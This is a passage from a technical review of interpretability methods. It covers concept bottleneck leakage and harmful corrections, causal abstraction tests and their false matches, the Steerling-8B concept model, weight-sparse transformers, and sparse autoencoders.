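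Almudévar and colleagues, for their part, concede that removing leakage reduces accuracy if the concepts are incomplete, although they see the loss as a sign that the model relies less on unnamed information. For future work, they suggest adding a variable to hold the relevant information that the concepts lack. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, because both would allow unnamed information as long as it stays out of the named variables.

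### How much of the gap is due to missing concepts

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, provide a check on the claim that incomplete concept lists make leakage necessary. They compared models on CUB with 22 concepts and on AwA2 with nine. They also trained a simple classifier on the true concept values, which shows how much of the answer the concept list contains.

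| | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck with true-or-false concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Their model, with 20 unnamed variables | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Simple classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

On AwA2, the leaky model did better than the classifier with the true concepts, so the unnamed variables supplied information that the list lacks. On CUB, the classifier with the true concepts reached 84.9%, more than any of the models achieved. Much of the strict bottleneck's shortfall there must come from mispredicted concepts, which the unnamed variables can compensate for. However, all pictures of a species share the same concept labels in this version of CUB, so the true labels may reveal properties that a particular photograph does not show.

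Marcou and colleagues also tried to make the unnamed variables respond to corrections. Their model learns how these variables usually vary with the concepts and adjusts them when a person corrects a concept. When they increased the number of unnamed variables to 500, correcting concepts left accuracy almost unchanged unless they also used Espinosa Zarlenga's training term. With the term, accuracy rose strongly as they corrected more concepts.

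### Corrections that make predictions worse

A standard bottleneck's variables can take any value, so correcting a concept requires choosing values to stand for "true" and "false". These are usually the variable's 95th and 5th percentiles in the training data, respectively. If the variable also carries other information, the correction overwrites it. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase a standard bottleneck's errors, even though corrections should help a predictor or at least do no harm. Their own models benefited most from corrections at low and medium penalties, except on AwA2, where leakage was low and all the methods did about equally well.

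Putting the additional information in separate variables does not solve the problem. Suppose an encoder wrongly sets "triangle" to 0 for blue triangles, and an unnamed variable has learned to turn on when this happens. The top layer has learned to reverse the value of "triangle" whenever that variable is on, so it classifies blue triangles correctly. If a person corrects "triangle" to 1, the unnamed variable stays on, and the top layer reverses the corrected value and gives the wrong answer.

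Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, published in October, prove that the two conditions for benign leakage do not prevent such harm. They measure the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = (average error after correcting S) − (average error with no corrections).

For any amount of harm, the paper constructs a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, and correcting the concepts does more harm than that amount. These conditions therefore do not limit the harm that correction can do, though the proof does not show that large harm is common. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, so it is more a revision of his earlier position than an objection to it.

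The June training term considers only the case where someone corrects every concept. With dozens or hundreds of concepts, a person is more likely to correct a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty for every step that makes the error worse:

max(0, error after the next correction − error before it).

If the error goes from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4 over three corrections, only the increase from 0.7 to 0.8 counts, and the penalty is 0.1. Checking every order would take too long, so training samples steps at random. The penalty cannot change the concept predictions, so the model cannot reduce the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately.

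The first test of the method used artificial data with five named concepts and between two and 15 hidden ones. Without either term, 84% of the possible orders for correcting the concepts included a harmful stage. The test on CUB used 80 lists of 50 concepts, with three models trained on each list and the concepts corrected in 512 random orders.

| | Neither term | June term | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
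| Harm after correcting all concepts | 0.0198 | −0.0019 | not given here |
| Largest harm along the way, average | higher than with the June term | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful stage | higher than with the June term | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Accuracy on species | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |

The last two columns show the effect of adding the October penalty. With the June term alone, correcting every concept reduced the error on average, but nine in ten correction orders passed through a stage that was worse than making no corrections. Adding the penalty reduced the largest harm by about 93%. Any increase in average error counts as harmful, however small, so the share of harmful orders makes the problem look bigger than the size of the increases does. But the person making the corrections can't tell whether they have stopped at a harmful stage.

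Verghese and colleagues found more harm when the concept list left out more of what the task needs. They concede that about half the correction orders still include a harmful stage, and that the training assumes a random order, which people would not follow. The June term also slightly raised the mean squared error of the concept predictions, from 0.141 to 0.156, and the new penalty lowered it only to 0.146. Harm is possible even with a complete concept list, because a person who corrects one of two related concepts and leaves the other wrong gives the top layer a combination that may never have occurred in training.

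### Reasoning shortcuts

A concept can also have the wrong meaning without any leakage. Some predictors combine a neural network that recognises concepts with a fixed rule that computes the output from them. If developers train such a predictor only on output labels, the network may learn concepts that satisfy the rule but don't match their names. This is called a reasoning shortcut.

Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and must output their exclusive-or. If it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, it still gets every answer right.

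| True digits | Digits as read | Exclusive-or, true | Exclusive-or, as read | "Both are 1", true | "Both are 1", as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule is correct and the predictor follows it exactly, so neither the predictor's accuracy nor a proof about the rule would reveal the fault. Measures of leakage would not reveal it either, because each variable contains information only about its own digit. The variables also meet both conditions for alignment, since the monotonic condition allows a variable to fall as its factor rises. Alignment lets a person work out the right name by turning the knobs, but it does not ensure that the existing name is right.

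A few labelled digits would expose the swap. A second task that uses the same network with the rule "both digits are 1" would also expose it, because the swapped reading gives the wrong answer for 0, 0 and for 1, 1. Training on both tasks would rule out this shortcut, although other rules may allow different shortcuts.

### Detecting a mislabelled extracted feature

Extracted features can have wrong names for a simpler reason. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature in a network trained on the coloured shapes. The pictures with the highest strengths all show red triangles, so a person names the feature "triangle". To test the name, an investigator can make pictures in which colour and shape vary separately and measure the feature's average strength. The results might look like this:

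| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Square | 1.9 | 0.0 |

The feature responds to red, so its name is wrong. The same pictures would also expose a misnamed bottleneck variable, or a TCAV direction learned from examples in which the two properties coincide.

Barbiero and colleagues' definition of a sound translation explains why the original pictures were not enough. A translation from one name to another is sound if both names apply to the same objects. "Red" and "rubrum", the Latin word for red, pass this test. In the training set, "red" and "triangle" also pass because they apply to exactly the same pictures, but a single blue triangle would make that translation unsound.

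If nobody runs this test, someone may still notice a wrong name in a bottleneck, because it can affect the output when a person corrects the concept or a developer uses it in a new rule. An extracted feature's name has no effect on the predictor, so the investigator has to test the name directly.

Extracted features can also mix concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compares his localisation condition with the aim of finding features that respond to a single concept, and notes that researchers who use sparse autoencoders generally accept leakage as unavoidable and try to locate it. The small response to blue triangles in the table above could be noise or a trace of shape, and only more pictures could show which. Testing a name against ten other yes-or-no properties requires 1,024 combinations for each value of the named concept, and the test still cannot rule out a response to a property that nobody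 thought to vary.

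## Whether the explanation follows the predictor's own computation

A correctly named variable may still play no part in the predictor's decision. To judge how well an explanation describes the predictor's computation, we need to know which steps between input and output it covers and how closely it matches them.

### Where each route leaves a gap

In a concept bottleneck model, the listed values and weights describe the top layer exactly but leave out the encoder.

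Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) show in *Can I Trust the Explainer?* that an unexplained first step can hide much of a predictor's computation. They studied a network that rates written reviews, in which one part selects a few words and the other computes the rating from those words alone. The selected words may still not fully explain the rating, because the two parts are trained together and can develop a code between them, which the researchers call a handshake.

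| The review contains | Selected word | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | very | 1.0 |
| "not good" | not | 0.1 |
| "good" without either word | good | 0.8 |
| None of these | none | 0.5 |

The word "good" matters in the first three cases, but the explanation includes it in only one. To detect a handshake, the researchers feed the selected words back in as a new review. Given only "very", this model selects nothing and returns 0.5, which exposes the code. If a model selects the same words again, deleting all the other words has left the rating unchanged. The test covers only deletion, since replacing one of those other words with a different word could still change the selection. An ordinary concept bottleneck doesn't allow even this test, because its encoder accepts pictures, not concept values.

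A surrogate covers the whole path from input to output, but only approximately. It can also summarise the predictor's behaviour well without describing what happened on a particular input. Camburu and colleagues illustrate this with a short program that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. Given a review with both "good" and "nice", the program finds "nice", returns 0.7 and never looks for "good". A common type of explanation averages each word's effect over versions of the review with words removed, which gives "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3. The score for "good" is correct in that the word would have mattered if "nice" had been missing, but the program did not use it here.

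Camburu and colleagues then used reviews without handshakes to test three post-hoc explainers, including LIME, on the real network. In some cases, the word an explainer ranked most important had no effect on the rating.

| What people use | What the explanation describes exactly | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A concept bottleneck | The top layer | The encoder |
| A network with a surrogate beside it | The surrogate's own calculation | Any difference between the surrogate and the network |
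| A network with a sparse autoencoder | The sum of features that approximates one layer | The reconstruction error and the other layers |
| An extracted program instead of the network | Every step from the program's inputs to its output | How another system produced those inputs |

When developers replace the network with the extracted program, the program becomes the predictor, so there is no gap between the explanation and the predictor. An extraction error then changes the predictor's behaviour instead of making the explanation false. The developers still have to test whether the program performs well enough, but they no longer have to show that it matches the network. VIPER's repaired Pong tree and the programs from MIPS can both replace the networks they were extracted from.

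Replacing the network with an extracted program does not explain decisions the network has already made. If a bank's network refused someone a loan last year, the reason given by a tree the bank adopts today may not be the network's reason. The program's inputs may also come from an opaque system. If a neural network estimated the ball's position for VIPER's tree, the developers would again have an unexplained encoder.

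### When a surrogate's properties carry over

If the network stays in use, a proof about the surrogate applies to the network only if someone has limited the difference between them. Let f(x) be the network's score for an input x and g(x) the surrogate's, with both marking x as positive when the score is above 0. Suppose someone has proved that

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ d for every x in a region.

If g(x) is greater than d, then f(x) ≥ g(x) − d > 0, so the network also gives a positive answer. If g(x) is less than −d, then f(x) ≤ g(x) + d < 0, so both answers are negative. The signs therefore agree wherever the surrogate's score exceeds d in absolute value.

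If d is 0.3, the network scores between 0.9 and 1.5 wherever the surrogate scores 1.2, so its answer is certain to be positive. Where the surrogate scores 0.2, the network could score anything from −0.1 to 0.5. To prove that the network marks every triangle in the region positive, a verifier has to show that the surrogate scores above 0.3 on all of them, not just above 0.

With several classes, each class's score may be off by up to d in either direction, so the surrogate's top class must lead by more than 2d to guarantee that the network has the same top class. Similarly, if recolouring a shape changes the surrogate's score by at most c, it changes the network's by at most c + 2d. A surrogate that ignores colour has c = 0, but with d = 0.3, recolouring could still change the network's score by as much as 0.6. The surrogate can therefore be used to limit how much colour could affect the network's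 score, but not to conclude that colour is irrelevant to it.

The tolerance in Hadad and colleagues' certified circuits is a bound of this kind. Finding d requires analyzing the network over the whole region, and taking the largest difference in a sample is not enough. A decision tree that returns only class labels has no score to compare, so a verifier would have to prove directly that the labels agree.

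### What 3,000 matching answers establish

Sampling is much easier, but it supports a weaker claim. Let p be the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give different answers. If an investigator draws n inputs independently, the chance of seeing no disagreement is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the surrogate disagreed with the predictor on at least 0.1% of inputs, the probability of finding no disagreement in a random sample of 3,000 would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An investigator who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the limit is roughly 3/n for a sample of n inputs, so reducing it to 0.01% takes 30,000 inputs. The sample must exclude any inputs that the developers used to build the surrogate.

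A predictor that makes a million decisions a year could still differ from its surrogate on nearly 1,000 of them, and those cases may share a feature. If one picture in 100,000 shows a blue triangle, there is a 97% chance that a sample of 3,000 contains none, so a surrogate that gets every blue triangle wrong would probably pass. The bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample. If the predictor is used where one picture in ten shows a blue triangle, that surrogate will be wrong at least 10% of the time.

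### Causal abstraction on a small network

Neither calculation shows whether the network reaches its answers by the same steps as the explanation. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing this, in which an algorithm correctly describes a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under such changes does not by itself locate each variable in the network. A constructive abstraction therefore also assigns each of the algorithm's variables a separate group of network variables.

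Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a task with two pairs of inputs. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. Psychologists use a version with pictures to test abstract reasoning, and humans and chimpanzees can solve it. With inputs x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1, an obvious algorithm is:

- B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, and otherwise 0
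- B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, and otherwise 0
- answer "yes" if B₁ = B₂

A simplified version of their network starts with four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

It then computes |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄| and outputs "yes" if the result is 0. When x₁ and x₂ match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0; otherwise one of them is 1. The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂.

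The swap test, or interchange intervention, checks whether the explanation follows the predictor's own computation. The investigator copies h₁ and h₂ from the run on a source input into the run on a base input.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | No |
| Source input 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | No |
| Base input with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |

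In the algorithm, the same swap changes B₁ from 1 to 0. B₂ is already 0, so the answer becomes "yes", as it does in the network. Both original runs gave "no", so the swap can't have worked by copying the source's answer.

The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source for each variable. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. Here it is 100% for both variables.

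The swap can show that a hypothesis is false. Suppose someone claims that h₁ and h₂ store the value of x₁. If they did, a swap with base input 1, 1, 0, 0 and source input 0, 0, 0, 0 would change x₁ to 0, break the match in the first pair and turn "yes" into "no". But h₁ and h₂ are 0 in both runs, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs "yes".

Trained networks rarely store variables so neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that this algorithm did not fit the individual units of a network trained on the task, but did fit after a rotation of its activations. The usual way to find such a rotation is distributed alignment search, which converts the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of these, converts the result back and runs the rest of the network. Training then adjusts the conversion, or alignment map, until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as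 possible. The resulting map can therefore produce the right answers in ways that the network never uses.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm if five assumptions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, no layer may lose information about the input, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task.

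The result is less surprising given the assumption that a layer retains everything about the input. A flexible enough map can then send each combination of base and source to a state that gives the required answer. The map can act as a lookup table, in which case its success reflects the map more than the network.

In the same group's experiments on the task with two pairs, linear maps became much less accurate in the network's third layer, which suggests that the comparisons are easier to find in earlier layers. Non-linear maps were near-perfect in every layer, so they gave no evidence of where the comparisons were located. They also scored over 80% on untrained networks.

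The researchers tracked a 410-million-parameter language model as it trained on ordinary text. It began to solve the task of choosing between two names around step 3,000. The most flexible map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed a similar trend to the model's. This is a reason to prefer linear maps, though the researchers say they cannot formally justify doing so. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task.

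The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Accuracy for the hypothesis that the network copies its first input stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The map's accuracy was also low when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. New sentences with familiar names had not exposed this weakness, so an auditor needs to hold out whole kinds of input, not just individual examples.

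Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map would in principle allow precise control over the network. But they think few such matches are good explanations. A good explanation should predict what happens on new inputs. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing two comparisons, the child should also solve it with arrows. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

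This reply gives auditors something to test, but it makes faithfulness a prediction about untried inputs, so the limits of sampling apply again.

### False matches with linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the lookup table but not every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular. They imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model does.

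To see how a map can exploit it, suppose the neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Another number in the same layer controls the verb, giving "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so this second number is −0.5 for both. The map then replaces the two numbers with their sum and difference.

| | Gender | Verb | Sum | Difference (gender − verb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
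| "Man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "Woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Man" with the sum from "woman" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

After the swap, the verb number is positive and the model writes "are". The map created this connection between gender and the verb, though it looks as if the model uses gender to choose the verb. The researchers call the result a parasite feature, which combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. They prove that linear maps can create such features whenever the two directions separate the cases clearly enough, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions.

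They found such features in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. One experiment used the nonsensical link between gender and verbs. The other used the plausible hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by storing whether to carry a one. If so, then when the model adds 27 + 64, which requires a carry, replacing the stored value with the one from 18 + 11, which doesn't, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using one of these maps, they found directions where swaps had this effect.

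But the model's addition seemed to depend little on those directions. Removing them lowered its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random directions left it at 99.12% on average. The direction that separated inputs with a carry from those without one was also at right angles to the direction along which the answer changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, the two directions could line up.

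This is strong evidence against that carry variable, though not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. It also doesn't rule out a carry stored elsewhere. The researchers concede that it is hard to define when two directions in a network are unrelated. An investigator can catch some false matches by combining the swap test with a removal test, as Harding's definition of representation requires.

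### How many explanations pass

Even without a learned map, a network can have many explanations that pass the accepted tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, which they searched in two ways, computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

- Starting from circuits, they looked for parts of the network that gave the right answer on their own, then for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, about 45,500 in total.
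- Starting from algorithms, they took two candidates and looked for neurons that matched each one's variables in every swap test. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

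The largest counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ. In another of their networks, two readings of the same circuit disagree only about the last neuron. It computes "not A" in one reading and "B and not A" in the other, where A and B are the values of the two neurons before it. These gates differ only when A and B are both 0, which never happens in normal operation according to the part the readings share. A swap could produce that combination and so distinguish the two readings.

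Only four of 56 formulas for exclusive-or passed the swap tests in that network. All four depend on whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. The tests did not show where the network stores the second fact, because two different neurons passed. An investigator could reasonably say that the network uses both facts and leave open where it stores the second.

It is unclear how far this extends to large models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network on a task that was still simple, telling handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

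### Whether several valid explanations are acceptable

Méloux and colleagues leave room for a pragmatic view, on which several explanations of a network are acceptable as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone control it. They compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

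They also consider stricter tests for readers who do want a single explanation. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit was not enough to leave only one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify every component it leaves out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing by the qualities of a good scientific theory, such as success on data that nobody had when they wrote the explanation. They also favour explanations that are hard to vary. With E for the explanation, they score it as

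log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

and call E hard to vary if no small change would improve the score. This penalises an explanation that someone has patched to fit awkward cases. The result still depends on the measure of complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three, which are the number of parts, the length of the description and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and they note that different measures may rank explanations differently.

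How much the choice matters depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor who only needs to know that the outputs meet a specification can use any explanation with a proof about the outputs. A developer who wants to monitor or edit the step "at least one input is 1" could choose either of two neurons, but would have to test the edit itself before relying on either.

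## What each approach costs in accuracy and whether it reaches large models

Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched networks with only a few neurons per layer, whereas large language models have billions of parameters. Building concepts into such a model requires annotation and computing power, and sometimes lowers accuracy. Extracting concepts afterwards preserves the model's accuracy, but the explanation leaves out part of what the model does.

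### Why a strict bottleneck loses accuracy

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, separate two sources of loss. Let Z be the representation, C the concepts, Y the true answer and Ŷ the best prediction that a readable formula can make from the concepts. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z).

The concepts may omit information that the representation contains, and the formula may be unable to use all the information in the concepts. For example, suppose a circle is labelled positive if its size is far from average in either direction. Size determines the label, but a formula that is a weighted sum can only favour large circles or small ones.

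Marcou and colleagues found that a strict bottleneck with a short concept list classifies birds and animals less accurately than an ordinary network. The gap is much larger for text, because a few hundred concepts cannot determine the next word. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories, using 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They measured perplexity, which is 10 when a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The strict bottleneck's perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size.

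Adding a residual, an unnamed channel for everything the concepts omit, closed most of this gap. But when the residual was unrestricted, changing a concept had only about a third of its effect in the strict bottleneck. The researchers therefore designed a model whose score is

F(c) + r(z),

where F uses only the concepts and r is the residual. Training fits F as if r did not exist, then fits r to correct F's errors without changing F. It also encourages r to stay the same when someone changes a concept. If setting "round" to 0 lowers F's score by 0.5, it should then lower the total by 0.5 too. This model had the lowest perplexity of the four concept-based designs and kept about two-thirds of the concepts' effect.

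In Barbiero and colleagues' experiment, switching off the residual returned perplexity to roughly the strict bottleneck's level, so most of the fluency comes from the residual, which has no named concepts. A reader can therefore learn what the named concepts contribute to a prediction but cannot work out the prediction from them. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design.

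### Labels for thousands of concepts

Concept labels are expensive, so developers often use other models to generate them. Barbiero and colleagues tested three models that process both pictures and text, using copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly intense red. In most cases, the models gave different answers about which of two copies was redder, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when the copies swapped places. A bottleneck trained on such labels would learn an inconsistent concept of red.

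Matching each new picture to the most similar example in a set sorted by redness fully corrected one model's ranking without retraining. The model's encoder already contained the information needed for the ranking, but someone had to supply the sorted examples.

Labelling on a much larger scale produced the training data for Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June 2026, describes the process:

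1. A language model with 24 billion parameters read 44 million short passages and wrote about 500 million tags for them.
2. Software sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,700 concepts, which the language model named.
3. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

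People checked a small sample of the concepts. They first saw only the words most strongly associated with each concept. In 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable idea, and in 17% that the words were incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the fit of the automatic names at 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 3.50 for names other people wrote.

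This is good evidence for the names but provides little evidence about the labels on individual passages. A language model rated those labels on passages that the smaller model had not seen in training, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. Steerling-8B therefore learned its named concepts from a large but noisy set of labels.

### Steerling-8B

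Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026. It has 8 billion parameters and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens by filling in masked parts of the text. Before the output layer, a concept module divides the model's hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of directions for the roughly 33,000 known concepts. The second, u, is a weighted sum of about 100,000 other directions, which the model learns on its own and which have no names. The residual, ε, is what remains. The output layer scores each token by multiplying h by that token's weights w, so the score also has three parts, k · w, u · w and ε · w.

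Training teaches the model to predict masked tokens and match the concept labels. It also trains the discovered concepts to capture what the known ones miss, without duplicating them. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model estimates the probability that a concept appears at least once in a passage. If its probabilities for three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. To limit leakage, training often replaces the model's concept predictions with the true labels and randomly switches off the residual so the model doesn't rely on it.

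The three parts always add up exactly, because ε is defined as the difference between h and the other two. The equation would hold even if the concepts were useless, so the size of each part matters more. Guide Labs measures the concepts' share of a score as

(|k · w| + |u · w|) / (|k · w| + |u · w| + |ε · w|).

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that concepts contribute an average of over 84% of the model's predictions on unseen text, and the technical report gives 87.6%. This share includes both known concepts, which have names, and discovered ones. If the known concepts contribute 1 unit, the discovered ones 6 and the residual 1, the share is 87.5%, but named concepts account for only an eighth of the total. The figure therefore does not support the claim in Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the design forces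 every prediction through human-interpretable concepts.

The company also removed the residual entirely, which had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence that the model doesn't depend on the residual, but it left the discovered concepts in place.

Barbiero and colleagues, who don't work for Guide Labs, tested how many known concepts a prediction depends on. Their score is 0 if small changes to the model's inputs affect the prediction only through the chosen concepts, and 1 if the prediction is unrelated to those concepts. The score fell below 0.1 with the 500 or so most active known concepts, but a person would struggle to inspect that many for one token. Keeping only 16 made the model's predictions worse. The researchers also excluded the discovered concepts from the calculation, so the test does not show how much the full model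 relies on named concepts.

### The effect of concepts on performance at scale

According to Guide Labs, Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, but not how much the module reduces accuracy, because the models also differ in their data and training methods.

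Guide Labs isolated the module's effect in a separate experiment at smaller scales, training two types of language model in a range of sizes, each with and without the module. It reports that the module adds a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The module's share of the parameters falls as models get larger, from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B.

Training the largest models in this experiment took about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and training Steerling-8B took about 250 times as many. Guide Labs fitted curves to the results of the small models that had concepts and used those curves to predict Steerling-8B's results.

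| Measure | Predicted | Measured | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (loss) | 2.61 | 2.72 | Lower |
| Concepts' share of the score | 0.919 | 0.876 | Higher |
| Match between concept names and favoured tokens, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 | Higher |
| Overlap between known and discovered concepts | 2.19 | 1.55 | Lower |

The predictions are fairly close for such a long extrapolation, though three of the four results were worse than predicted. The comparison covers only the version with concepts, so it doesn't show how an ordinary model of the same size and training would have performed. The three concept measures improved with scale in the small models, but the curves fitted to them explained only 50% to 73% of the variation between models. The company designed and ran these tests itself.

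### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Developers can also simplify a language model's structure without choosing any concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which nearly every weight is zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

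The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every component outside it was fixed at its average value. On average, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model in place severely harmed performance on its task.

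The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to choose the closing mark.

Researchers could use the circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes it with two brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05, and the predicted mistake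 is that the model closes it with only one.

The full model did make this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused the full model to close a simple list twice. Geiger and colleagues say a good explanation should predict behavior on new inputs. Successful predictions of this kind are stronger evidence than the circuit's performance on the task the researchers used to find it.

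Gao and colleagues report that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, both for training and for use. They could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. They chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, which took about a day each. They could only partly understand the third, which tracks the type of a variable. They also acknowledge that fixing components at their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness, a weakness that the certified circuits of Hadad and colleagues address.

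*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary transformers.

Sparse weights alone do not produce disentangled factors. A neuron with only two connections can compute the difference between a circle's size and its position, which mixes the two factors. Gao and colleagues call a circuit disentangled when the computation for one task is compact and separate from the rest of the model. Nothing in their training refers to factors or concepts, and they found that some concepts were still spread over several components that also did other work. Barbiero and colleagues likewise note that sparsity limits how a model computes but not what its components mean.

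### Features extracted from large models

Sparse autoencoders already work on language models much larger than any weight-sparse transformer. Researchers have used them to find features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and safety-relevant behaviour. The original model is unchanged, so it loses no accuracy unless someone replaces its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Barbiero and colleagues cite recent work in which predictions became less accurate when they had to pass through extracted features.

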